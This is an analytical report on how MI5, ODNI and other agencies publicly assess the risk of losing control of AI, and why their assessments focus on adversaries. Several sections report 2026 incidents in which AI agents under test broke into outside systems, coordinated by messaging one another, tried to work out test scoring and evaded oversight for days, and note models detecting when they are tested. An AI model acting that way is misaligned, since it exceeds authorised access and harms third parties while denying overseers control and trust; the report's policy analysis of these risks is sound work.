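McCallum committed MI5 to very little. He said the public would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be "thinking deeply, today" about what defending the country might require in the years ahead, and told his audience, "We're on the case." He announced no team, budget or deadline, and did not promise to publish anything.

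He was just as careful about the future, citing the risk of "hype and scare-mongering". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as, on the whole, an optimist about technology. He did not say how likely an AI system was to evade control, when this might happen, or what such a system might do.

On his more usual subjects, McCallum gave figures from MI5's own investigations. He reported a 35 per cent rise in a year in the number of people MI5 was investigating for involvement in state threats, and more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. In October 2025 MI5 had no comparable casework on AI systems that had escaped their operators, or none that he was willing to mention, so a number would have been a guess. His caution was reasonable, though he could have described one plausible scenario without giving its probability.

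McCallum said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. Security services usually look for an adversary with both the capability and the intention to do damage. An AI system that could be dangerous without any intention, as McCallum describes, is more like a hazard than a threat in the National Risk Register's terms.

Press reports went further than the speech. The Independent wrote that British spies had "begun work on tackling" the risk from rogue AI, although McCallum had spoken only of scoping it out and thinking about it. Insurance Journal (2025) mentioned the "Terminator" films, a comparison he had tried to avoid. A House of Lords Library briefing for peers said he had included loss of control as a "potential future threat", although his own word was "risks", but it added that the likelihood and severity of loss of control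 were uncertain.

### Two recommendations in the 2026 US assessment

In March 2026 ODNI addressed human control in two sentences of its short passage on AI. After noting worldwide interest in generative AI, ODNI wrote that it was essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". It then listed uses for AI in war and intelligence and wrote that these carry risks that require "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment.

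Both sentences are recommendations rather than assessments of what is likely to happen. ODNI did not say how likely humans are to lose control, or when that might occur. It did not identify the machines, who operates them, or what they might do if control failed. It also did not say who should carry out the engineering, which could be the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or private companies.

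Recommendations are unusual in this kind of document, because American analysts by long custom describe the situation and leave policy to others. The agencies probably think human control could be lost, since they would otherwise have little reason to call it essential. But almost any safety advice implies that the danger it addresses is possible, and the recommendations do not indicate whether this one is remote or serious.

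ODNI also left unclear what it meant by "autonomy", a word it used in three ways within a few paragraphs. It first listed autonomy, learning and creativity among the human abilities that AI lets machines simulate. It then said that AI could increase the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles, which sounds like an advantage in that sentence. Finally, it called autonomy a risk that engineers must reduce. In the military section, it used the ordinary military sense of the word when it described "autonomous weapons systems" in Ukraine.

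The second sentence could therefore be about weapons. The list before it covers targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis. A drone that attacks a target its commander didn't choose would be a good example of a risk in "these applications". On this reading, ODNI wasn't thinking of a general-purpose model that breaks out of a laboratory's test environment. The first sentence is broader but vaguer.

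At the start of the chapter, ODNI wrote that AI and quantum technologies create new risks that "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". This was a sensible request, but Congress ordered the Annual Threat Assessment to get such analysis from the intelligence community. For example, the agencies could have judged it very unlikely that an AI agent would, in the coming year, break into another organisation's network without instructions. That forecast would have looked poor by the end of July, but officials could have compared it with events and asked what the analysts had missed.

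### Machines that may "autonomously violate" American interests

In her prepared statement for the Senate hearing, which ODNI published, Gabbard repeated that humans must remain in control of how AI is used. She added that they must also control the "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

Gabbard's sentence is still a recommendation, since it begins with what will be "critical to ensure". But it also raises the possibility that machines themselves might harm Americans, and "autonomously" suggests that they might do so without a human order. The assessment treats loss of human control as something to avoid, without stating a consequence. Few senior US intelligence officials have come as close as Gabbard to describing autonomy risk in public.

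The claim is weaker than it sounds, because "may threaten to" contains two hedges and "interests" could mean anything from a citizen's privacy to the survival of the country. Gabbard's office extended the danger to "all domains", a military phrase that usually covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, so the statement does not specify where the harm might occur.

A more conventional reading is also possible. A Chinese or Russian weapon that selects its own targets could "autonomously violate" American interests while doing exactly what its commanders built it to do. The next sentence in the statement is about China's ambition to lead the world in AI, which makes this reading more plausible. Gabbard gave no example that would show which reading is right. Her only concrete case of AI causing harm was the August 2025 extortion campaign, which people chose to carry out.

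### How scientists assessed the same risk

Six weeks before the US assessment, more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments commissioned this series of reports after the Bletchley summit to summarise the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. The 2026 report has a section on loss of control.

They concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without help. They did not give a probability because experts disagree widely. Some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think it is likely enough, or would be severe enough, to deserve attention now.

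The scientists also explained that the risk depends on three conditions. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control. It would also need a tendency to use that ability, which might come from poor training or from someone's instructions. Finally, people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity, for example with access to important computer systems and little supervision. Researchers can look for evidence of each condition separately. They had already found that some models could detect when they were being tested, which makes it harder to discover how a model will behave in ordinary use.

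This is a real assessment even though it contains no number. A minister who read it would know the current state of the evidence, why experts disagree, and which developments should cause more concern. The scientists relied on published research, so an agency could write something similar without secret sources.

| Passage | Probability | Date | What might escape control | What might happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
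| *Global Trends 2040*, 2021 | "Low-probability", for a whole group of dangers | None within the 20-year period | "Runaway AI", with no definition | Damage to life on a global scale |
| McCallum, October 2025 | None: only "may" | None: "the years ahead" | Autonomous AI systems | Unspecified harm |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None: experts disagree | None, but systems of the time were not yet capable of it | General-purpose AI systems | AI systems undermine oversight, and people cannot regain control or can do so only at extreme cost |
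| ODNI, March 2026 | None | None | "The machines" | Not stated |
| Gabbard's statement, March 2026 | None: only "may" | None | "Machines" | They "violate the interests" of Americans |

The scientists, like the intelligence agencies, were unwilling to give odds or a date, so it is unfair to criticise ODNI for that omission alone. It is more telling that ODNI, unlike the scientists, did not explain how people might lose control or what evidence would show that the danger was growing.

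### When agents under test broke into real systems

In the cases that became public in the summer of 2026, a company gave AI agents a task in a test environment it believed was closed, and the agents reached computers that belonged to someone else.

The largest case was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that had been set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. The OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian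 government system in June is known as the Medicare breach, after the country's public health insurance scheme.

These cases are examples of autonomy risk as defined earlier, because the agents took actions their operators had not authorised. They did not involve loss of control in the severe sense, since the companies were able to stop the agents once they found out what was happening.

The delay in finding out is more worrying. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its own agents had probably been responsible. McCallum had warned nine months earlier of systems that might evade "oversight and control". OpenAI's agents had clearly evaded oversight, though they did not permanently evade control.

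The breaches also expose a gap in ODNI's advice. ODNI had called for careful engineering before AI applications are "broadly deployed", which assumes that the danger begins when many people start to use a system. These agents did their damage during testing, when engineers are supposed to find such problems, so an agency that had followed the advice exactly would have been watching for danger at the wrong stage.

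It is less clear how the breaches affect the scientists' conclusion that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control. The agents showed relevant abilities by working together, getting past barriers and remaining undetected for a time. But the companies had asked some of these agents to practise hacking, and mistakes in the tests gave them the opportunity. Nothing suggests that the agents could have kept running after their operators tried to shut them down. The conclusion may still be correct, but it is less reassuring than it was in February.

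### What the agencies have said since

McCallum was more direct about AI in his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that beyond misuse lie "the potential risks posed by AI itself", which specialists call the alignment problem. The term refers to the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. He said that humans had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are", that this was "genuinely novel", and that it deserved serious attention, including in MI5.

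Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports the same point in a separate sentence, saying that AI presented "a risk in itself". No senior official in an allied intelligence service appears to have said this so plainly before. McCallum also used the word "actor" for a future AI system, a term intelligence services normally use for a state, a group or a person. A year earlier he had compared AI to something that could cause harm without meaning to, but now he was describing it in the language the services use for adversaries.

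But McCallum's warning was general. In the passage that LBC quotes, he did not mention that summer's breaches or give a probability or date. His explanation also fits the breaches badly. An AI system doesn't have to be smarter than people to cause harm, and the agents Anthropic was testing reached real organisations because people had set up the tests incorrectly. A service that waited for an AI that could out-think everyone would miss cases like these.

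McCallum was more specific about misuse. He said MI5 had caught terrorists who were trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Among forms of misuse, he attached the "greatest weight" to AI's potential to help people make biological weapons, though he said this had not happened yet. He did not say whether he considered misuse more or less serious than the danger from AI itself, though some headlines treated biological weapons as his greatest worry about AI in general.

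The speech contained a practical commitment, which the 2025 speech had lacked. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that draws on specialists from the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats. Anews' *AI could change the stakes on bioweapons* (2026) quotes McCallum as saying that the centre is "producing all-source assessments which separate the bluster from the realities". "Producing" suggests that the work has already begun.

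Answering questions after the speech, McCallum said the centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments did not offer competing views. El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic account based on Politico's reporting, adds that the centre will study emerging trends and help rank AI threats, while ministers decide how to respond. McCallum also said that the MI5 teams who consider what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years were seeing those timescales shrink because of AI. This remark concerns how people will use AI's growing capabilities.

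It is unclear from these accounts whether the centre will examine AI systems that act without instructions or only people who misuse AI. The AI Security Institute is involved and has teams that work on loss of control, which is a reason to expect the centre to examine such systems. The centre does not seem to have published any assessments, and its main readers are in government. The terrorism centre is one precedent for wider publication, because it sets the national threat level, which is public.

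Outside commentators have not pressed MI5 on this point. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith welcomed the new centre because militant groups can cheaply produce personalised propaganda. She thought McCallum had said too little about the algorithms that radicalise teenagers.

Members of Parliament were also asking about the breaches at the time. On the day of the speech, an OpenAI representative told a committee of MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light, saying "I cannot assure the committee," according to Constantin. Most of what the public knows about these events has come from the companies responsible and the researchers they allowed to investigate.

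The Australian Signals Directorate has come closest to an official intelligence judgment on the breaches, with its October 2026 remark about new threats from the unintended actions of AI agents. The admission is important because the directorate treated such actions as an existing threat, whereas McCallum had spoken of potential risks. It was also writing after an AI model had entered an Australian government system. But the directorate's statement is very short and includes no estimate of how often such breaches are likely, which systems are most exposed, or whether the next one could do more damage.

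Neither the directorate nor ASIO seems to have published a separate assessment of the Medicare breach, and no US or British intelligence body appears to have published one on any of the cases by November 2026. The agencies may have discussed them in classified reports, and some investigations may still be under way. US law requires ODNI to send Congress its next Annual Threat Assessment by 1 February 2027, which will be the first since the breaches became public.

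## Why the assessments concentrate on what adversaries do with AI

No intelligence official appears to have explained publicly why the agencies write so much about adversaries who use AI and so little about AI systems that act without instructions. Any explanation is therefore partly inference. Six causes seem plausible: the law, the way analysts judge threats, the short period the US assessment covers, the kind of evidence agencies collect, the priorities of political leaders, and the removal of secret material before publication.

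### Foreign intelligence and American companies

The United States Code's *Definitions* (2023), a section of the National Security Act of 1947, defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations or persons, or about international terrorism. The legal term "intelligence" also includes counterintelligence, which concerns foreign spies, saboteurs, assassins and terrorists. Information about an AI agent that breaks out of an American company's test environment fits neither definition.

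The definition has changed with events. Congress added it to the Act in 1992 and expanded it to include terrorism in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September.

A separate rule limits what agencies may collect inside the United States. *Executive Order 12333* (1981, last amended in 2008) bars agencies other than the FBI from gathering foreign intelligence there to learn about "the domestic activities of United States persons". American companies build most frontier AI, and a company incorporated in the United States counts as a United States person unless a foreign government directs and controls it. The CIA therefore could not secretly collect information on OpenAI's tests just to find out whether the company's AI agents misbehave.

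But the law leaves much more room than these two rules suggest. Congress also defines a wider category, "national intelligence", which covers threats to the country's "people, property, or interests" and "any other matter bearing on" national or homeland security, if they concern more than one agency. An AI agent that shuts down hospitals would easily fit this definition. Congress adopted the wording in 2004, when it also dropped the word "Foreign" from the name of the programme that covers the agencies' work.

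The executive order also allows agencies to collect information that is public or that a company agrees to share. For example, an analyst can read what OpenAI and METR published about the attack on Hugging Face, and an agency can test a model that its developer hands over. The domestic rule restricts what agencies can find out in secret, but they can still write about public information.

ODNI's 2026 assessment already cites public health figures showing that fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025. It covers the subject because foreign traffickers supply the drugs, but the example shows that ODNI is willing to use civilian data to describe harm inside the United States.

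The law does not seem to be the main obstacle to warning about AI accidents. If a company in Shanghai lost control of an AI agent that then spread to American networks, even the narrow definition would cover the accident, because it would be an activity of a foreign organisation. The rule about United States persons would not protect the company. ODNI has therefore been free to warn of accidents at foreign laboratories, but it has written instead about what Beijing wants from AI and how it plans to get it.

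American executive orders do not bind the British, Dutch and Australian services, and OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign companies to them. Yet these services have written only a few passages about AI that acts on its own, a little more than ODNI has. The law probably explains why agencies know less about American models than about Chinese hackers, but it does not explain why they leave out AI that acts on its own.

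### The same outage as an attack and as an accident

Analysts often judge a threat by multiplying an actor's capability by its intent, so if either is zero, the threat is zero. This makes sense for most of their work. A militia that hates the United States but has no weapons is not much of a threat, and neither is France, which has nuclear weapons but no wish to use them on Americans.

Traces of this approach appear in the foreword to the 2026 assessment, where ODNI says that intelligence provides early warning of changes to "adversary intent and capabilities". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, describes a common method in national security that treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. "Threat" covers who acts and why, including their intentions and capabilities. Technical faults in an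 AI system come under "vulnerability", as weaknesses in the thing under attack. ODNI has not published a formula for choosing its topics, so the link between this way of thinking and the assessment is an inference.

A malfunctioning AI system has no intent in the usual sense. Suppose a group of 20 hospitals lets an AI agent manage its computer network. The agent deletes the records that allow staff to log in, and the hospitals lose their systems for two days, at a cost of $100 million. This could happen because criminals hid an instruction in an email that the agent read, or because a technician asked the agent to free up storage space and it chose the wrong files.

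The table scores both versions in two ways, with invented numbers.

| | Attack | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, from 0 to 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Intent, from 0 to 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **Threat score (capability × intent)** | **16** | **0** |
| Chance in the coming year | 2% | 5% |
| Cost if it happens | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Expected loss (chance × cost)** | **$2 million** | **$5 million** |

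The agent scores higher on capability than the criminals because it already has access to the network. The first method gives the accident a threat score of zero, while the second rates it two and a half times as serious as the attack. Different numbers would change the second result, but the first would stay at zero no matter how often the agent made such mistakes or how many patients died.

If an analyst then multiplies the threat score by vulnerability and consequence, the result for the accident is still zero. The Federation of American Scientists partly avoids this problem because it does not say that the three factors should be multiplied. It also advises policymakers to ask who or what the relevant actor is, and lists "autonomous AI systems themselves" as one possible answer. In October 2026, Ken McCallum similarly described a future AI system as an "actor".

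A better solution is to replace intent with tendency, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. The British risk register doesn't require a judgment about intent either, since officials score only likelihood and impact.

The US government has a category that would cover both versions of the outage. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI incident response" as dealing with "intentional or unintentional" failures, including "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". Officials can therefore start repairing an AI system before they know whether anyone meant harm. Threat analysts usually start by establishing who caused the failure. This is a habit they could change, and it seems a plausible reason why an analyst would begin with China or a ransomware gang.

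### One year ahead

ODNI's threat assessment focuses mainly on the next year, so an analyst who expects AI to escape human control in 2035, if ever, could reasonably leave that risk out of this year's edition.

But ODNI often looks further ahead. Besides its missile forecast for 2035, it wrote in 2026 that armed conflict may threaten American interests through the end of the decade, and that rivals would probably look for new ways to defeat American satellite networks over the coming decade. It also described a quantum computer that could break encryption, without knowing when one might arrive. The introduction allows for slower dangers, and many AI researchers would include loss of control among them.

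The breaches of 2026 are a stronger objection, since they began the month after ODNI published its assessment. If analysts left out such incidents because they seemed distant, the analysts misjudged how soon they would happen.

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* looks 20 years ahead but gives loss of control over AI only two words, "runaway AI". A shorter time horizon may explain why ODNI does not discuss machines that nobody can ever switch off, but it cannot explain why ODNI omits smaller failures that have already happened.

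### Who has the evidence

Spying reveals little about how a model behaves when nobody has told it to do harm, so developers and testing institutes hold most of the evidence.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so it could see what the models could do. Under new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it could test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Experts from other parts of government could take part through a joint task force.

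By then, intelligence agencies had at least a possible way to get this evidence. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has been the most open about this. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, which covered an August speech by deputy director Tim Kosiba, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in a new testing programme. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* adds that the programme is voluntary and that developers may let officials see a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The programme excludes models that anyone can download and alter. Kosiba did not confirm that any developer had let the NSA see an unreleased model.

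Even with full access, the NSA might not learn what it would need to know about autonomy risk. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026 behind the programme, directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Such a test measures how well a model can hack when asked, but not necessarily how often it will hack without being asked. Testers might still come across unprompted hacking while running it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a hacking test.

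The agencies will also gather evidence as users of AI. In the memorandum, the White House wants the most advanced models to reach intelligence officers "without delay" and to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Agencies that take this seriously will keep records of what goes wrong. But the records will probably go to the officials who buy and secure software, and the memorandum doesn't require those officials to share them with the analysts who write threat assessments.

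A shortage of evidence is a good explanation for the thin coverage before the summer of 2026. That explanation became much weaker in August, when METR and OpenAI published their accounts of the Hugging Face attack. In February, scientists had also written a useful assessment of loss of control from published research alone. But three months is a short time for the agencies to agree on a joint text about a new subject.

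### What political leaders ask for

Intelligence agencies work for political leaders, who decide what they want to know. Under Executive Order 12333, the White House expects collection to follow "intelligence priorities set by the President".

President Trump put those priorities in writing for AI in the June memorandum, which instructs the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The instruction covers foreign chips, models and uses of AI, and foreign policies on AI that threaten American security or "strategic competitiveness". It does not include analysis of American models that malfunction. The memorandum also directs agencies to help American developers protect their systems from outsiders, for example from distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

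This is the closest thing to an official explanation of why the assessments concentrate on adversaries. It came three months after the 2026 assessment, so it cannot have influenced that text, but it may well influence the next one.

The administration also has a policy to defend. The White House opens the June executive order by saying that America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar* reports that Jay Clayton, who is both Director of National Intelligence and head of the president's AI task force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who believes this has a reason to see foreign competitors as the main danger and American caution as a disadvantage.

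Clayton's public remarks in October fit that pattern. Prosecutors had just accused an OpenAI software engineer of hiding a recording device in an office where the company held confidential meetings. Clayton said the case showed why winning the race was a matter of national security (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). Three days later he told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had "significant technical capability" and that the United States had to stay ahead of them. He accepted that AI "amplifies" the risk to water, electricity and defence systems, and proposed hardening those systems against "nefarious actors".

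But the customer explanation fails for the earlier years. Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with a new government testing centre, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). His administration plainly cared about the safety of American models, yet the assessments that its intelligence chief, Avril Haines, published in 2023 and 2024 did not discuss autonomy risk. In 2023 the British government likewise limited its intelligence-informed forecasts to misuse, even as it prepared to host a summit on AI safety.

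The present administration is also interested in more than foreign rivals. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June directives as a move towards a more cautious and "custodial" stance. The charter of Clayton's task force includes a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force has 120 days to report. If the count began on 4 October, the day President Trump announced Clayton's appointment, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the same day as the next Annual Threat Assessment.

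The customer's influence is easiest to see in the race with China, which had become more central to the AI coverage by 2026. But that influence cannot have created the gap, because the gap already existed under a president with different priorities.

### What stays classified

The public assessments may leave out material that the classified versions contain. Since June, the government has been making more of its AI work secret. In the memorandum, the White House ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days. The memorandum's public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, so the definition may belong with that annex. That is a guess, and a drafting error would explain the unused definition equally well.

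ODNI also has no new public findings from the testing centre, CAISI, to quote in an unclassified assessment. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cites people familiar with the matter. In November the centre, by then under a new name, was still not publishing its research, and the Associated Press reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, but ODNI could have quoted its public findings without revealing any secrets.

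This explanation is hard to test, because outsiders can't compare the public and classified versions. One argument against it is that agencies usually withhold details and sources but still mention the subject. In 2026 ODNI wrote openly about a Russian satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon, which must be one of the more closely guarded subjects in the document. Accidents at AI companies are much less secret, since the companies announced several of them.

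However, the election section disappeared in 2026 although the agencies were still working on the subject. They could also be working on AI that acts without instructions, but there is no public evidence that they are.

### Dangers without an enemy

Intelligence agencies have assessed many dangers that nobody intended. In his January 2019 Worldwide Threat Assessment, Daniel Coats warned that the United States and the world would remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or other large outbreak, which could kill huge numbers of people and damage the world economy. He named no adversary and gave no date, and the first known cases of COVID-19 appeared eleven months later. In the same document, he judged that climate change was likely to fuel social discontent and competition for resources.

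ODNI gave health and climate change their own sections in later editions, and in October 2021 the National Intelligence Council published an estimate of how climate change would affect American security up to 2040. The British government went further in January 2026 and published a national security assessment devoted to biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse. According to that assessment, there was a realistic possibility that some ecosystems would begin to collapse from 2030, and the consequences would include food shortages, migration and conflict.

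| Danger | Where it comes from | When | Who has most of the evidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, US assessment of 2019 | Usually nature | Any year | Health agencies and scientists | A direct warning |
| Climate change, US assessments of 2021 to 2024 | Emissions worldwide | Under way, over decades | Climate scientists | A section of its own |
| Ecosystem collapse, UK assessment of 2026 | Human activity and climate change worldwide | From about 2030 | Ecologists | A whole document |
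| AI acting without instructions, US assessment of 2026 | Mostly American companies | First known breach in April 2026 | Developers and testing institutes | Two sentences of advice |

These cases are evidence against several of the proposed causes. Viruses and dying reefs have no intentions, and much of the damage from climate change lies far beyond the coming year. Spies discovered neither problem, and analysts had to borrow the evidence from scientists. The legal definition of foreign intelligence predates all these documents and did not prevent any of the American ones.

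The cases also suggest that a hazard usually gets into a threat assessment because of what analysts expect it to make people do. Extreme weather stayed in the 2026 assessment because ODNI expects it to drive migration, and the British assessment covered ecosystems largely because hungry people move and governments fight over food.

An AI accident could qualify in the same way. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government and respond in kind. ODNI's analysts may know little about why the agent did it, but they have studied Chinese leaders for decades and are well qualified to judge how those leaders would react. They have not published such a judgment, though neither the law nor their usual methods would prevent them from doing so.

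The treatment of climate change and health after 2024 is the best evidence that political leaders influence the assessments. By 2026 neither topic had a heading in ODNI's table of contents, although the law and the science had not changed. The administration had changed, and Gabbard had used its National Security Strategy to structure the assessment. But a change of president does not explain this by itself, because Coats warned about pandemics and climate change during Trump's first term. How closely the Director chooses to follow the president's priorities seems to matter at least as much.

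The comparison with AI is imperfect because advanced AI comes mainly from a few American companies that the government regards as a national asset, while pandemics, climate change and ecosystem collapse do not. ODNI could describe those threats largely through their effects abroad without criticising anyone the president wanted to support. The nearest British precedent is the risk register's entry based on the 2024 IT outage, but CrowdStrike, the company behind the faulty update, was American.

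### Which causes survive

The one-year focus is the weakest of the six explanations, because ODNI ignores it when a subject seems important enough and because the first breaches came within the year. The law and the shortage of evidence are stronger explanations, and they reinforce each other. Agencies may not spy on American developers to see how their models behave, so they depend on what the companies publish or agree to share. That would make any assessment less detailed and less confident, which gives cautious drafters a reason to limit the subject to two sentences.

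Analysts' habit of looking for an actor with intent probably affects which subjects they think of first. The hazard cases show that they can set this habit aside when asked or when the danger becomes obvious. Political leaders could have asked about AI that acts without instructions, but there is little public sign that an American president asked the intelligence agencies about it before the summer of 2026. The request in the June 2026 memorandum is about foreign AI. Of the six causes, only the influence of political leaders, the agencies' customers, is supported by a written instruction, and only it helps explain both what ODNI added in 2026 and what it removed.

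The removal of secret material remains a possible but unproven cause.

A simpler explanation, which overlaps with all six, is that the analysts concentrated on adversaries because adversaries were doing most of the damage. Until the summer of 2026, nearly all public cases of serious harm from AI involved people who meant to cause it, such as propagandists, extortionists and armies. ODNI has also tended to write about a use of AI once someone is visibly engaged in it, as it did with drones and targeting. This explanation would make the analysts' focus reasonable, and it fits the record up to March 2026 at least as well as any theory about law or method.

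The next US assessment should help to separate these explanations. If the gap was mainly due to a lack of cases, the 2027 edition should discuss the several that ODNI now has. If it covers Chinese and Russian use of AI in detail but still leaves out the breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere, the president's instruction to concentrate on foreign AI will look like the more likely cause.

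## Who should assess the risk of losing control of AI

Intelligence agencies publish little about the risk of losing control of AI, and observers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some think the restraint is sound because AI mainly makes existing threats worse. Others think the agencies are failing to warn of the risk. Still others think the institutes that test AI models should assess it, since they have most of the evidence. A survey of national security practitioners, published in September 2026, contains some support for each view.

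### The case for restraint

Ken Klippenstein, an independent journalist who covers national security, makes the most direct case for the agencies. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), he argues that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". Propaganda, hacking and fraud all existed before AI, which increases their volume and speed. He traces the fear of chemical and biological weapons back at least to the Clinton administration.

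Klippenstein also distrusts nearly everyone else in the debate. AI companies that warn of catastrophe attract attention, and may get licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng favour models that anyone can download, and strict rules would hurt that business. He says the intelligence agencies are also "far from immune to threat inflation", which makes their calm about AI more persuasive.

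Some specialists share his scepticism about the worst scenarios. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the arguments for them "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). The article also cites the research organisation RAND, which concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because strict safeguards protect their control systems. RAND added that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if AI gained unauthorised access.

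Klippenstein bases his case on three statements quoted from the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment: that humans should keep control of the machines, that careful engineering should guard against the risk of AI autonomy, and that AI and quantum computing are expected to have a significant impact on national security. He calls these the "sum total" of what the 18 agencies say about AI's dangers.

He quotes all three accurately, but ODNI also writes that AI and quantum technologies "open up new risks" that need serious analysis, and that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American security advantages. It says AI could influence cyber operations and help design weapons.

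Klippenstein's most important omission is the phrase "new risks", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the agencies see AI only as a magnifier of existing threats. Two of the three sentences he does quote are equally hard to reconcile with it, because losing control of a machine is not just a larger version of an old threat. Defense One (2026) read the sentence on autonomy as a warning about warfare, which would bring it closer to Klippenstein's view, but the sentence about controlling "the machines" is not limited to warfare. He is right that ODNI does not mention human extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising.

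His other official source, the Department of Homeland Security's latest threat assessment, supports him better. The department describes AI as "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face", and most of the problems it lists are familiar ones such as disinformation and financial crime. But it finished the assessment in September 2024, so the document doesn't reflect officials' views of the AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026.

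Those breaches are the best reply to the magnifier argument. Fraud, propaganda and hacking for profit all start with a person who wants something, and AI helps that person get it. But nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) puts the number of corporate and government systems that rogue agents breached this year in the hundreds. The sceptics also set a very high threshold for concern, because even if AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, it could still shut down a hospital network that nobody meant to harm.

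A defender of the agencies could answer that the breaches did limited damage, that the companies stopped them, and that a list of the gravest threats to the country has to leave out a great deal. That is a better argument for restraint than the one about magnified threats. It also fits OODA Loop's opinion piece. *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defends the report against what it describes as annual complaints that the text is too vague, too cautious or "not alarmist enough". However, that dispute was about subjects such as cyber risk, not control of AI.

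Klippenstein's point about threat inflation is weaker for AI than for most subjects. Agencies may exaggerate a danger when their political leaders want to hear about it. The current administration wants to hear about Chinese competition and wants American companies to move fast, so an official could play down accidents at those companies without going against political pressure.

### Has there been a failure of warning?

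Warnings are supposed to give a government time to prepare. ODNI gave no public warning of the breaches that began soon after its 2026 assessment. Anyone who thinks warning is the agencies' main job can reasonably call that a miss, even if few people outside the agencies did better.

The obvious remedy would be a National Intelligence Estimate, in which the agencies jointly assess a single question at greater length than the annual report allows. The National Intelligence Council produced one on climate change in 2021. But hardly anyone prominent seems to have called publicly for one on loss of control, and those who come closest ask for something slightly different.

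Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argued in February 2025 that advanced AI would create five hard problems for national security, including "artificial entities with agency". They wanted security officials to treat this as part of their job, alongside the more familiar problems of new weapons and shifts in power between states.

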